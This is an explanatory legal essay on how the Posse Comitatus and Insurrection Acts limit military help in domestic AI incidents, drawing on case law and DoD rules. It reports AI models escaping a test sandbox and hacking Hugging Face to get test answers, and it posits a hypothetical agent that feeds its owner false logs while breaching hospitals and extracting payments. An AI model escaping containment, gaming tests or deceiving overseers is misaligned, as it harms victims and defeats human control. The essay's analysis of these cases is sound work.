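# Posse Comitatus and Insurrection Act limits on military roles in domestic AI incidents

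## What do these laws forbid, and why would an AI incident raise them?

The Posse Comitatus Act, a United States criminal statute from 1878, bars the federal armed forces from civilian law enforcement unless the Constitution or an Act of Congress expressly authorizes it. The most important Act that does is the Insurrection Act, a set of provisions with roots in the 1790s. Both laws grew out of conflicts over rebellion, taxes and the policing of the South after the Civil War. An AI incident could raise them because a government facing an AI system that nobody can stop might turn to people experienced in fighting inside computer networks or able to seize a guarded building at short notice, and many of those people serve in the military.

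### The text and where it came from

The Posse Comitatus Act punishes anyone who "willfully uses any part of" the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws". It allows exceptions "in cases and under circumstances expressly authorized by the Constitution or Act of Congress". The penalty is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both.

A posse comitatus is a group of people whom a sheriff calls up to put down lawlessness in the county. The posse in a Western film is the same thing, as the Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* points out. Sheriffs rarely do this now, so the Act's words "or otherwise" matter most today. Any use of troops to execute the laws is enough to break the law, even if no soldiers are lent to a sheriff. Congress never defined "execute the laws", and the courts have developed several competing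 tests for it.

Before 1878, soldiers did this kind of work fairly often. The Constitution doesn't explicitly forbid using a standing army to control civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*. Early Congresses let the president call out the militia against insurrection or obstruction of the laws, and in 1807 Congress added the regular Army and Navy. Federal marshals could also summon a posse, and people at the time understood that it might include soldiers. In theory, soldiers in a posse took direction from the marshal, while soldiers sent to suppress an insurrection replaced civil authorities who had failed.

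After the Civil War, federal troops enforced the law in the former Confederate states despite those states' strong opposition. The National Constitution Center's *Explaining the two historical acts in the National Guard controversy* traces the Posse Comitatus Act to the political settlement that took those troops out of the South. The Act was signed on 18 June 1878 (Zdatny, 2026, *Notes on the Posse Comitatus Act*). According to the Brennan Center, Congress wanted to keep the army from interfering with Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation that white Southern governments were then building. The Center still wants the Act strengthened, arguing that the principle of keeping soldiers out of civilian government is older and better than the motives of 1878.

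The original statute reached only the Army. Congress moved it into the federal criminal code in August 1956, in a version that also covered the Air Force. The defence act of December 2021 added the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2021). This changed less than it seems to for the Navy and Marine Corps, because military regulations and other statutes already held them to the same rule. The Coast Guard remains outside the statute because Congress has expressly given it law enforcement duties. The 2021 wording still helps somewhat in a computer emergency, because Cyber Command, which defends military networks and conducts cyber operations, draws its teams from several services, and nobody can now argue that the statute itself covers only some of them.

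When the Congressional Research Service updated its history of the Act in 2018, it knew of only a handful of prosecutions and attributed compliance to military self-restraint. In a fast-moving emergency, therefore, government lawyers advising a commander will probably be the first to interpret the Act, and a judge would rule on it later, if at all.

Once a president has validly invoked the Insurrection Act (10 U.S.C. 251–255), federal troops may police civilians directly without violating the Posse Comitatus Act, according to *Troops, Police and the Line in the Sand* (2025), a guide for military readers. A president may invoke the Insurrection Act at a state's request to suppress an insurrection, and in certain other circumstances without the state's consent. The Brennan Center counts it among 26 statutes that expressly authorise the military to execute laws, including provisions on guano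 islands and federal timber in Florida.

### Three ways to serve in the National Guard

Whether the Posse Comitatus Act restricts National Guard members depends on who commands them. The Guard consists of state and territorial forces with both state and federal duties. Protect Democracy's *Understanding the National Guard* divides Guard deployments into three types.

When the National Guard is on state active duty, the governor commands it and the state pays. Governors commonly call up the Guard this way for hurricanes and wildfires, and according to the reference site PolicyRisk, they need no federal permission to do so. The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply, and Guard members may do police work if state law allows it.

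Under Title 32 status, named after the part of the federal code that governs it, the federal government pays and may suggest the mission, but the governor stays in command, so the Act is generally understood not to apply either. Both Trump administrations used this status to bring Guard units from other states into Washington, D.C., in the summer of 2020 and from August 2025. The Brennan Center calls this a loophole because, apart from the chain of command, these missions look much like the federal operations that the Act restricts.

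Under Title 10, the president takes command of Guard members as part of the federal armed forces, and the Posse Comitatus Act binds them until they return to state control. President Trump put California Guard members under Title 10 in 2025 over the governor's objections, as Newsday reported. A photograph on Just Security's *Posse Comitatus* page shows soldiers from one of these units, the 143rd Military Police Company, setting up a security perimeter in the town of Mecca, California, on 18 June 2025.

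The District of Columbia's National Guard always answers to the president, but the Justice Department has for years maintained that the Guard can operate as a militia outside the Posse Comitatus Act.

A Guard cyber specialist responding to an AI emergency under a governor's orders is outside the Act. If the president federalised the unit, the specialist would come under the Act, even if they were still doing the same task on the same servers.

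### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an AI system acting on its own initiative broke into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Such break-ins had previously been hypothetical.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems over a weekend. The agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Staff used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, fixed the vulnerability and rebuilt the affected machines. They reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was.

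On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had turned down the models' usual refusals for the test and put them in an isolated environment. The models found a way out to the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI interpreted this as the models fixating on a narrow goal and going to extreme lengths to reach it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

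The dates matter more here than the technique. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the escape to the internet happened on 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July and made the connection the next day. It also conceded that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

For about a week, an American company knew an AI agent had attacked it, but nobody responding knew whose agent it was. Suppose the damage had been worse, and an official had been deciding on 17 July whether to call in Cyber Command. The intruder could have been a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or, as it turned out, a test conducted by another company in the same industry. A lawyer would want to know which, because the law treats soldiers defending the country against a foreign power differently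 from soldiers investigating a domestic computer crime.

The two companies and their outside specialists handled the incident without needing soldiers. OpenAI deactivated and locked away the unreleased model involved, which it could do because it owned the model. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

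### What response plans ask governments to do

Researchers who plan for worse incidents than this one use the term loss of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They mainly ask governments to prepare by agreeing on a definition and detection criteria, tracking compute (the chips and data centres on which AI runs), considering whether to make companies report incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

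Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call for emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to enact. They sort incidents by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. The mildest category, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm but less economic damage than the threshold US agencies use for a national-level event. The Hugging Face intrusion appears to fit this category. The next category, "bounded" loss of control, covers great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.

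The most drastic demands come from Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. His plan for an AI system that actively resists control has three levels:

- Class 0 means closer monitoring and targeted isolation, up to and including the shutdown of a single data centre.
- Class 1 means cutting or segmenting networks and denying the system compute, by shutting down clusters of machines or whole cloud regions.
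- Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as electric power, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage in order to avoid something worse.

The most extreme ways he mentions of bringing about Class 2 conditions are high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and nuclear weapons, which only a military could supply. But the legal difficulty begins with the mildest measure, closing a single data centre, because someone has to go in and shut it down if the operator refuses.

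### The example case

Extreme scenarios are a poor test of the law, because officials facing the end of civilisation might ignore it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper published in October, uses a more moderate scenario for that reason. That scenario, described below, is the example case from here on.

A mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model from its developer and adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many customers keep their machines. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware, so the developer cannot switch the agent off.

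Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders can respond. Throughout, it feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

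Colgan and colleagues also assume that the agent cannot quickly set itself up somewhere else, which helps the government a good deal. Some agents apparently could, and trying to shut one of them down would probably not work.

The incident is hard to classify. Breaking into hospitals and taking money look like crimes, and stopping crimes is police work. But a failing hospital network also looks like a disaster, and governments often send troops to disasters. No foreign power is involved, and no human seems to have intended any of it. The firm that owns the agent is both the source of the problem and a victim of the agent's deception.

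In such a case, hospitals and utilities that cannot remove the agent themselves would want help finding it, revoking its access and keeping it out. Civilian agencies might ask the military to help defend these networks by having Cyber Command's specialists work inside the private systems.

Another request would be to collect data. The firm's logs are false and nobody has a full list of the stolen access, so investigators would need traffic records, server images and account data from the data centre and the victims. Much of this data would belong to people with no connection to the agent.

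The most forceful request would be for troops to take over the facility. If the operator were unwilling, unreachable or compromised, officials might ask them to enter the building, disconnect its network lines, seize the machines or cut the power, including the backup supply. The building would also hold other customers' machines.

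## Which military acts count as law enforcement?

For each of the three requests in the example case (defend networks, collect data, close the building), the first question is whether the soldiers would be executing the laws. If not, the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't apply and no exception is needed. Much of what judges have written about that phrase traces to criminal trials that followed a 1973 armed standoff in South Dakota.

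### Wounded Knee and the three tests

In February 1973, members of the American Indian Movement and local Oglala Lakota supporters occupied the village of Wounded Knee on the Pine Ridge reservation. FBI agents, US marshals and Bureau of Indian Affairs police surrounded it for about ten weeks. The Army lent armoured personnel carriers and other supplies, and its officers gave advice, but it never took over the siege. National Guard members serviced the vehicles.

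Prosecutors later charged several people with obstructing federal officers. To convict, they had to prove that the officers had been acting lawfully. Defence lawyers could therefore argue that if the marshals and the FBI had used the Army illegally, their clients hadn't obstructed anything lawful. Three federal trial judges then assessed much the same military help, and each asked a different question about it.

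In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), a judge in South Dakota asked whether civilian officers had made "direct active use" of soldiers to enforce the law. Making an arrest, searching a building or interviewing a witness would count as such use, but delivering or maintaining vehicles or advising on tactics would not. Under that test, the loan of the armoured carriers was irrelevant to the defence.

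A Nebraska judge was stricter in *United States v. Jaramillo* (1974). He asked whether military involvement had pervaded the activities of the marshals and the FBI. He, too, saw no problem with borrowing equipment, but he had a reasonable doubt because military personnel came with it, so he acquitted on the obstruction charge.

In *United States v. McArthur* (1975), a judge in North Dakota asked whether the military had subjected civilians to power that was regulatory, proscriptive or compulsory, meaning that soldiers had given them rules, forbidden them things or forced them to act. An officer does none of this to civilians by advising a marshal. The judge convicted the defendants, and an appeals court affirmed the result in 1976.

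The Congressional Research Service treats the three tests as alternatives, so conduct that fails any one of them violates the Act. It also defines executing the law more generally, as performing a task that belongs to a civilian body or one assigned to troops solely for the purposes of civilian government. The choice of test can decide a case. For example, a Cyber Command team might sit beside FBI agents for a month, telling them which servers to examine and what to look for. The team would probably pass the *McArthur* test because it compels nobody, but a judge who followed *Jaramillo* might well find that it had pervaded the investigation.

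A fourth Wounded Knee case, *Bissonette v. Haig* (1985), was a civil suit. People who had been in the village claimed that officials had confined them within an armed perimeter, and that using the military in breach of the Act made this an unreasonable seizure under the Constitution. The appeals court let the suit go ahead. It was ruling on whether the complaint stated a valid claim, so it took the allegations as true and never found that anyone had broken the Act. The judge in the Los Angeles case, discussed below, nevertheless cited it as a finding that the siege broke the Act. The government's lawyers replied that it wasn't a Posse Comitatus case and that the military wasn't involved, but the alleged breach of the Act was part of the plaintiffs' argument. A cordon that stops people from leaving is also a much plainer exercise of compulsory power than a borrowed vehicle.

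Later courts mostly applied the tests to drug cases. *Newsom v. Trump* (Breyer, 2025), the Los Angeles ruling, surveyed most of the decisions in this table. *Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, McArthur et al., 2025), the government's appeal against that ruling, relied heavily on the two Navy cases from the 1990s about ship searches.

| Case | What the military did | Did it break the Act? |
|---|---|---|
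| *Hartley* (1986) | The Air Force told civilian authorities about an unidentified aircraft | No |
| *Bacon* (1988) | One Army investigator worked on a drug case with a sheriff's office | No |
| *Yunis* (1991) | The Navy housed and transported a suspect who was in FBI custody | No |
| *Khan* (1994) | The Navy helped to find and intercept a ship carrying drugs, and provided backup security | No |
| *Klimavicius-Viloria* (1998) | The Navy brought equipment for a ship search, showed the Coast Guard how to use it, and supervised the people arrested | No |
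| *Dreyer* (2015) | A naval investigator looked online for people sharing child abuse images, and his findings supported a search warrant | Yes |

Judges have evidently allowed the military to give a good deal of help when civilians took the decisive steps. The Navy could supervise prisoners after the Coast Guard had arrested them, even though such supervision is close to compulsion. The investigator in *Dreyer* lost because he and his colleagues had started the inquiry.

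### What the Defense Department forbids

Commanders usually work from a list rather than from these cases. The list exists because section 275 of Title 10 requires the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations that bar service members from taking direct part in "a search, seizure, arrest, or other similar activity" when they assist the police, unless another law authorises it.

Unlike the Posse Comitatus Act, section 275 carries no criminal penalty of its own. The Act probably applies only inside the United States, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the chapter containing section 275 appears to apply worldwide. If a military team pursued an AI agent across rented servers in several countries, its work abroad could fall outside the Act but still be subject to the regulations issued under section 275.

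The main regulation is Defense Department Instruction 3025.21, *Defense Support of Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies*, issued on 27 February 2013 and amended in 2019. (Breyer's opinion dates it to 2023, apparently in error, since the government's brief gives 2013.) Both sides still treated it as the governing text in late 2025.

The instruction bars troops from searching, seizing, arresting, or stopping and frisking people on behalf of the police. It also bars surveillance or pursuit of individuals, undercover work, interrogation, evidence collection, and crowd and traffic control. It permits indirect help, such as lending equipment, training police officers, giving expert advice, and passing on information that troops came across in the normal course of military operations.

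The list was written for streets and vehicles, and some of its terms apply to networks more clearly than others. Copying a server's contents for prosecutors looks like collecting evidence. Watching one customer's account for a week looks like surveillance of an individual, at least if the customer is a person. It's less clear whether the list covers watching an AI agent that operates through a few hundred stolen accounts, because the account holders are individuals but the agent being targeted is not.

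The department can make its rules stricter than the Act, so a soldier who breaks the instruction hasn't necessarily committed a crime. Judges can also find that something the instruction allows violates the Act. In practice, though, a cautious military lawyer will follow the instruction when deciding what to approve in an emergency.

### Acts with a military purpose

Troops don't violate the Act when they serve a military purpose, even if the police also benefit. Under this military-purpose doctrine, the armed forces can investigate theft from their own bases or guard their own secrets. In *United States v. Hitchcock* (2002), the doctrine allowed military investigators to take part in a drug inquiry into a civilian in Hawaii because they wanted to know how much of his LSD was reaching a military base.

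The instruction protects acts done primarily for a military or foreign affairs reason, even if they incidentally benefit the police. It excludes acts done mainly to help the police and the use of a military reason as a pretext. *Dreyer* illustrates the limit, because the naval investigator had searched for suspects across all of Washington State without limiting himself to people with military ties.

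Suppose the agent in the example case broke into an Army hospital's systems as well as those of the civilian hospitals. Cyber Command could remove it from the Army's systems, study how it worked and give the FBI what it learned. If the same team then followed the agent into a civilian hospital's systems because prosecutors wanted the logs, the military justification would be much weaker. A lawyer could still argue that the Army needed to find out how the agent might return. The strength of that argument would depend on when the team decided to go in, who asked it to, and what it did with the logs. Commanders therefore have good reason to write down their purpose at the start.

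### Who counts as part of the force

The words "any part of" in the Posse Comitatus Act cover more than uniformed troops on duty. Courts have applied the Act to civilian employees of the armed forces and to off-duty personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service. So the Defense Department can't avoid the Act by sending civilian analysts in place of uniformed ones. It can sometimes arrange for the Coast Guard, which is outside the Act, to take the lead. In *Klimavicius-Viloria*, for example, Navy personnel did much of the labour while the Coast Guard did the searching.

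Whether the statute covers contractors is less certain, because neither its text nor the Service's summary of who is covered mentions them. A security company that Cyber Command hired to search private servers isn't obviously part of the Army, but the officers directing it are. A court could treat the contract as a way for those officers to do through others what they may not do themselves.

A similar question is whether Cyber Command would be using a part of the armed forces if it released its own AI agent to hunt for the rogue one on private servers. The argument that software is only equipment, like the armoured carriers at Wounded Knee, is weak when a military crew runs the agent. The crew is part of the force, and a soldier who searches a server with a program is still searching it. In *Dreyer*, the investigator found his suspect with a computer program, and the judges treated the search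 as his own. The equipment argument is stronger if the military hands the agent over and FBI staff run it, which would look much more like a loan.

Section 275 adds a complication because it restricts direct participation by a "member" of a service, and a program isn't one. It could also be hard to prove that a breach of the Act was wilful. An officer might launch an agent with orders only to map a network, and the agent might go on to copy private files. The officer would have used the agent, but perhaps not wilfully used it to search. None of the decisions described here involved an autonomous agent, so all of these arguments are untested.

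### The Los Angeles ruling

After protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids in June 2025, President Trump put about 4,000 California Guard members under federal command, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth sent about 700 Marines. A headquarters called Task Force 51 controlled both groups. California sued, and Breyer, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, held a three-day trial in August and ruled on 2 September that the government had wilfully broken the Posse Comitatus Act.

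Much of the evidence came from the military's documents. The task force's training slides listed twelve functions that the Act forbids, but troops were also told orally that they could perform four of them: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. The Defense Department reasoned that the president's order to protect federal property, personnel and functions had created a constitutional exception, but Breyer found no such exception.

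He also relied on a 10 June email in which a representative of the Army headquarters involved coached civilian agencies on wording their requests. The representative told them to write "protection" instead of "security", and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". The representative added that the troops couldn't do a task if it couldn't be put in terms of protection.

The task force answered 64 requests, and until mid-July its troops went along on about three-quarters of immigration enforcement operations in and around Los Angeles. Breyer singled out four operations as unlawful:

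- In Long Beach on 13 June, troops and military vehicles helped to cordon off a boulevard while FBI and drug enforcement agents looked for someone who had thrown rocks at a protest.
- At a marijuana farm in Mecca on 18 June, more than 300 troops accompanied about 200 federal agents and set up a perimeter with riot shields and vehicles. The farm was over 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles, and there was no specific threat.
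- At MacArthur Park on 7 July, about 80 troops took part in an operation whose stated mission was a "show of presence". Some of them manned points that closed a stretch of road to traffic.
- At a cannabis farm in Carpinteria on 10 July, between 100 and 120 troops helped to block a road, mainly because the operation would have gone more slowly without them. A video showed them physically turning away a woman with a megaphone.

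In Breyer's view, the troops' shows of force exerted regulatory, proscriptive and compulsory power over the surrounding public. He also found that troops pervaded the agents' work because they matched or outnumbered the agents they were supporting. In earlier cases, he noted, the military's help had been passive and isolated. Here it continued for months on orders from top officials, and local police got two hours' warning at MacArthur Park and none before the farm raids.

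Breyer did not find all of the troops' conduct unlawful. A Marine had put a veteran in flexible handcuffs for about 25 minutes after the man twice tried to enter a federal building, then handed him to civilian officers without questioning him. Breyer considered this too isolated to break the Act. He also accepted that troops could go on guarding federal buildings. He did not list a second farm raid on 10 July, in Camarillo, among his examples of unlawful conduct. Agents there had called for troops after crowds threw rocks and damaged federal vehicles, so the need for protection was much easier to see.

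The government argues that protecting people who enforce the law isn't itself law enforcement. Shumate and colleagues compare the troops to Secret Service agents, who don't exercise the president's powers by guarding the president. They argue that no soldier in Los Angeles investigated a crime, carried out a search warrant or made an arrest, and that in *Khan* and *Klimavicius-Viloria* the same appeals court had approved backup security for law enforcement operations. They add that repeating a lawful act doesn't make it unlawful, and that the ratio of troops to agents has no bearing on what the troops were doing.

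Some of this is persuasive. Breyer never discussed *Klimavicius-Viloria*, in which the Navy did more hands-on work than the troops at Mecca. He also cited *Dreyer* for the idea that systemic involvement violates the Act, but according to the government, the judges in that case used the word only when deciding whether to exclude evidence. The Navy cases, however, concerned ships, with hardly any public to control. A roadblock in a city can stop people who have nothing to do with the operation, which is the kind of power *McArthur* addressed. The Carpinteria video shows troops stopping someone, but Breyer conceded that it was unclear whether the Long Beach blockade had kept any civilian off the road.

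The training slides also weaken the government's case, because the department would hardly have needed a special exception for blocking traffic to protect agents if that were plainly not law enforcement. The government can answer that a department may train its troops to a stricter standard than the law sets, and that non-lawyers' views of the Act are weak evidence of its meaning.

The two sides also disagree about intent, though both cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Breyer considered it enough that officials knew they were ordering troops to act beyond their usual authority, even if they believed an exception applied. The government replies that a wilful breach requires knowing that the conduct is unlawful, so officials who sincerely believed they were acting lawfully can't have committed one. An official facing an AI emergency would probably have a lawyer's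 memo approving the operation. The memo would be a nearly complete defence on the government's reading but might offer little protection on Breyer's, although he noted that criminal enforcement wasn't at issue in his court.

The government also argued that the tests were irrelevant to the Guard, because the statute the president had used to call it up allowed it to execute the laws. That statute, section 12406 of Title 10, applies when, among other things, the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws", and it lets him call up as many Guard members as he considers necessary to execute them. Shumate and colleagues read this as the express permission that the Posse Comitatus Act requires, and point out that President Nixon relied on the same authority when he called up the Guard to execute the postal laws during a strike in 1970. They would limit the permission to Guard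 members and to the particular laws that the regular forces couldn't enforce.

Breyer thought the argument would nullify the Act. He noted that the Defense Department's own lists of exceptions don't include section 12406, and he doubted that Congress would hide so large a power in a procedural provision. The wording favours the government more than he allowed. But the argument depends on a valid call-up, and Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, reported that the federal appeals court for the western states held in October 2026 that this call-up was likely illegal. That ruling removes most of the argument's force, at least in this case.

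Mirasola (2025), in *The Lingering Uncertainty in Judge Breyer’s Newsom v. Trump Ruling*, credited the judge with uncovering important facts but thought he had left critical legal questions unanswered. One such question is which fact mattered most. Breyer listed the number of troops, the duration, the shows of force, the lack of real threats and the sidelining of local police, but did not say how many of these could be absent without changing the result. A dozen federalised soldiers might hold a cordon around a data centre for one night, with the local police chief's agreement and a credible threat to the agents inside. That operation would share little with the one in Mecca except the perimeter.

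Breyer ordered the Defense Department to stop using troops in California to execute the laws, including through arrests, searches, seizures, patrols, traffic and crowd control, and evidence collection. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered a longer pause. On 12 January 2026, with neither side objecting, its order in *Newsom v. Trump* (2026) put the whole appeal on hold until related appeals from California and Oregon were resolved. The government asked to drop the Oregon appeals two weeks later (Murguia, 2026, *Oregon v. Trump*), and the October ruling decided one of the California appeals. The hold allows either side to ask the court to take up the Posse Comitatus question sooner. Breyer is a trial judge, so other judges are free to reject his reading of the Act unless the appeals court adopts it.

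## What help may the military give without the Insurrection Act?

The military can give civilian agencies a good deal of help even if the president doesn't invoke the Insurrection Act. Congress began listing the permitted kinds of help in 1981, and the list is now chapter 15 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Military Support for Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies*. The Congressional Research Service counts the chapter's provisions, sections 271 to 284, among the express exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act. That label overstates what most of them allow, because section 275 still bars direct participation in law enforcement. Only the provisions on weapons go much further.

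### Information, equipment and advice

Section 271 authorizes the military to give the police information from its normal training and operations. It also requires planners to consider the needs of the police, as far as practicable, when they design those operations.

Under section 272, the Secretary of Defense may lend equipment, a base or a research facility to federal, state or local police. In the example case, the Secretary could lend the FBI an isolated military test network to run a captured copy of the agent. Section 273 also allows the Secretary to provide expert advice and training in the use of equipment. A military engineer could therefore explain to FBI staff how the agent hides its stolen credentials and leave them to do the searching.

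Operating the equipment is harder to justify. Section 274, the U.S. Code's *Maintenance and operation of equipment*, lets troops run equipment when the head of a federal law enforcement agency asks, but mainly for drug, immigration, customs and terrorism cases. Ordinary computer crime isn't on that list. The tasks the section names include tracking ships and aircraft, aerial reconnaissance and transporting officers. For other purposes, troops may operate equipment only if they don't participate directly in a law enforcement operation. A soldier could probably keep the FBI's borrowed servers running, but running the program that searches a suspect's files would be direct participation, as it was in *Dreyer*.

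Two conditions apply to most of this help. The Secretary must refuse help that would harm military preparedness, and the agency receiving help usually has to pay for it, unless the work is part of normal training or brings the military a roughly equal benefit. The preparedness condition could matter a good deal if an AI agent were attacking military and civilian networks at once, because defending both would require the same specialists.

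The remaining sections are narrower. Section 278 preserves powers that existed before the chapter, section 279 puts Coast Guard officers on Navy ships to make arrests, section 280 provides for police briefings on what help is available, and section 281 lets state and local governments buy equipment through the Defense Department.

Section 284 covers drug trafficking and transnational organised crime. It allows more kinds of support, including intelligence analysis and, in the text of the U.S. Code, the upgrading of computer software. Section 275 applies to this support too. The agent in the example case takes money from victims much as an extortion ring would, so investigators who suspected a gang could ask for this support in good faith. But the statute defines organised crime as associations of individuals, so investigators would lose that justification once they knew the agent was acting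 alone.

### The weapons exceptions

In 1996 Congress gave the military a larger role in emergencies involving biological and chemical weapons. It widened the provision, now section 282, to all weapons of mass destruction in 2011. The procedure is as follows:

1. The Attorney General asks the Secretary of Defense to help enforce the criminal laws on biological weapons, chemical weapons or weapons of mass destruction (sections 175, 229 and 2332a of Title 18).
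2. The two officials jointly determine that there is an emergency. The weapon must pose a serious threat to US interests, and civilians must lack ready means to counter it. The military's special abilities must be "necessary and critical", and enforcement must be likely to suffer seriously without them.
3. The Secretary determines that helping won't harm military preparedness.
4. Troops may then operate equipment to monitor, contain, disable or dispose of the weapon or its elements.

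The president doesn't have to issue a proclamation, and no governor has to agree. Matching provisions in the criminal title of the U.S. Code authorise the Attorney General's request. Section 175a covers biological weapons, section 229E covers chemical weapons, and section 2332e, *Requests for military assistance to enforce prohibition in certain emergencies*, covers weapons of mass destruction.

Section 282 doesn't automatically let troops make arrests, help search for or seize evidence, or help collect intelligence for law enforcement. The two departments must write joint regulations, which may allow these acts under two conditions. The first is that the act is necessary for the immediate protection of human life and civilian officers can't do it. The second is that the act is "otherwise authorized", either by the power to contain and disable the weapon or by some other law. The statute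 puts neither "and" nor "or" between the conditions, so it's unclear whether both must hold. If they must, a soldier who could save lives by making an arrest would still need a second source of authority. Reading the conditions as alternatives makes better sense of an emergency law, but a cautious lawyer would check that both are met.

Congress allowed broader military help in cases involving nuclear material. Section 831 of Title 18 expressly overrides the Posse Comitatus Act and permits the military to help with arrests, searches and seizures.

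| Emergency | Who asks | Who must agree | May troops arrest or search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes involving nuclear material (18 U.S.C. 831) | Attorney General | Secretary of Defense, after both find an emergency that civilian officers can't handle | Yes |
| Biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction (10 U.S.C. 282) | Attorney General | Secretary of Defense, after both find an emergency | Only under the conditions described above |
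| Bombings of public places, government facilities, transport or infrastructure (10 U.S.C. 283) | Attorney General | Secretary of Defense, with no joint finding required | Only under similar conditions |

### A pathogen and a cyberattack

Suppose someone uses an AI model to design a pathogen and releases it in a city. That person has used a biological weapon, and section 175 applies even though AI helped design it. If the two officials made the necessary findings, military specialists could test for the pathogen, seal off contaminated equipment and destroy what remained of the weapon. The FBI would ordinarily make the arrests.

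A release that no human intended would be harder to fit into the statute, because section 175 punishes people who act knowingly. If an AI agent deceived several laboratories into each making a harmless-looking part, perhaps nobody would have committed the crime. The Attorney General could probably still ask for military help at first, since section 282 covers activities "relating to the enforcement" of the law and investigators need not know the culprit before they start. The basis for that help would weaken as it became clear that no person had acted knowingly.

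Section 282 probably doesn't allow troops to act against the AI system either. It allows them to disable the weapon and its elements. A server that controls a device for releasing the pathogen could well be an element, but one that helped design the pathogen months earlier probably isn't.

An AI-run cyberattack has no equivalent exception. The definition in section 2332a covers bombs and similar devices, and weapons that use toxic chemicals, biological agents or radiation. The AI agent in the example case uses none of these, however many hospitals it disrupts. The closest case would be an AI agent that took control of a chemical plant and released poisonous gas. The Justice Department could argue that the plant had become a chemical weapon, and troops could then help contain the gas. Officials couldn't safely stretch the definition to cover malicious software in general, because the Posse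 Comitatus Act requires express authority.

Congress doesn't appear to have enacted a law giving troops powers against a cyberattack comparable to those in the nuclear exception. In March 2026, the list of sections in Title 10, Chapter 15 of the U.S. Code had no entry on cyberattacks or AI, though an exception could be elsewhere, as the nuclear one is. A broader law, passed in 1999, let the Secretary help civil authorities respond to terrorism at the Attorney General's request, whatever the weapon, but it applied only until 30 September 2004, according to the Code.

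### Disaster relief

If hospital networks were failing, officials might prefer to treat the incident as a disaster. The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, lets the president send federal help after declaring an emergency or a major disaster, usually at a governor's request. A major disaster is a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. An emergency can be any situation where the president decides that states need federal help to save lives or protect property, so a severe AI incident would fit that category more easily. Even before a declaration, a governor can ask the president to have the military do emergency work for up to ten days.

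Under the Stafford Act, troops can carry patients, deliver generators, clear wreckage and help restore essential services temporarily. They gain no police power, because federal agencies responding under the Act use the authority they already have, and the armed forces have no general authority to police civilians. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, active-duty troops rescued people and delivered supplies in Louisiana, while Guard members under the governor's command could also help with policing.

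Even this may take too long for a hospital whose equipment is failing. Under immediate response authority, a local commander can act without approval from above. Defense Department Directive 3025.18 allows this when a civil authority asks for help, conditions are imminently serious and there is too little time to get approval. The commander may then temporarily lend people and equipment to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage. Officials must reassess the help within 72 hours.

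A commander near one of the hospitals in the example case could send medics, portable equipment and radios that night. The directive prohibits using compulsory or regulatory power over civilians, in language close to the test from *McArthur*. A department can't create its own exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, so the directive couldn't have granted that power anyway.

### Guard units under a governor

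Most of these limits don't apply to Guard units under state control. A governor could put the state Guard's cyber specialists on state active duty and, if state law allowed, have them help the police search a server. The president could seek the same help with federal money under section 502(f) of Title 32, which lets Guard members support missions "at the request of the President or Secretary of Defense". The D.C. Circuit's *District of Columbia v. Donald J. Trump* (2025) explained that this is only a request, so a governor can refuse. Earlier Title 32 missions included the Covid-19 response and airport security after the September 2001 attacks.

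This works best when the victims, the specialists and the servers are all in one state. In the example case, the agent has victims in many states, and the data centre that houses its servers might be in a different one. States can lend each other Guard units by agreement or through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which requires the receiving governor to declare an emergency first. It is much more doubtful that a president can use Title 32 to send one state's Guard into another state that doesn't want it. The D.C. Circuit called such a deployment for law enforcement "constitutionally troubling".

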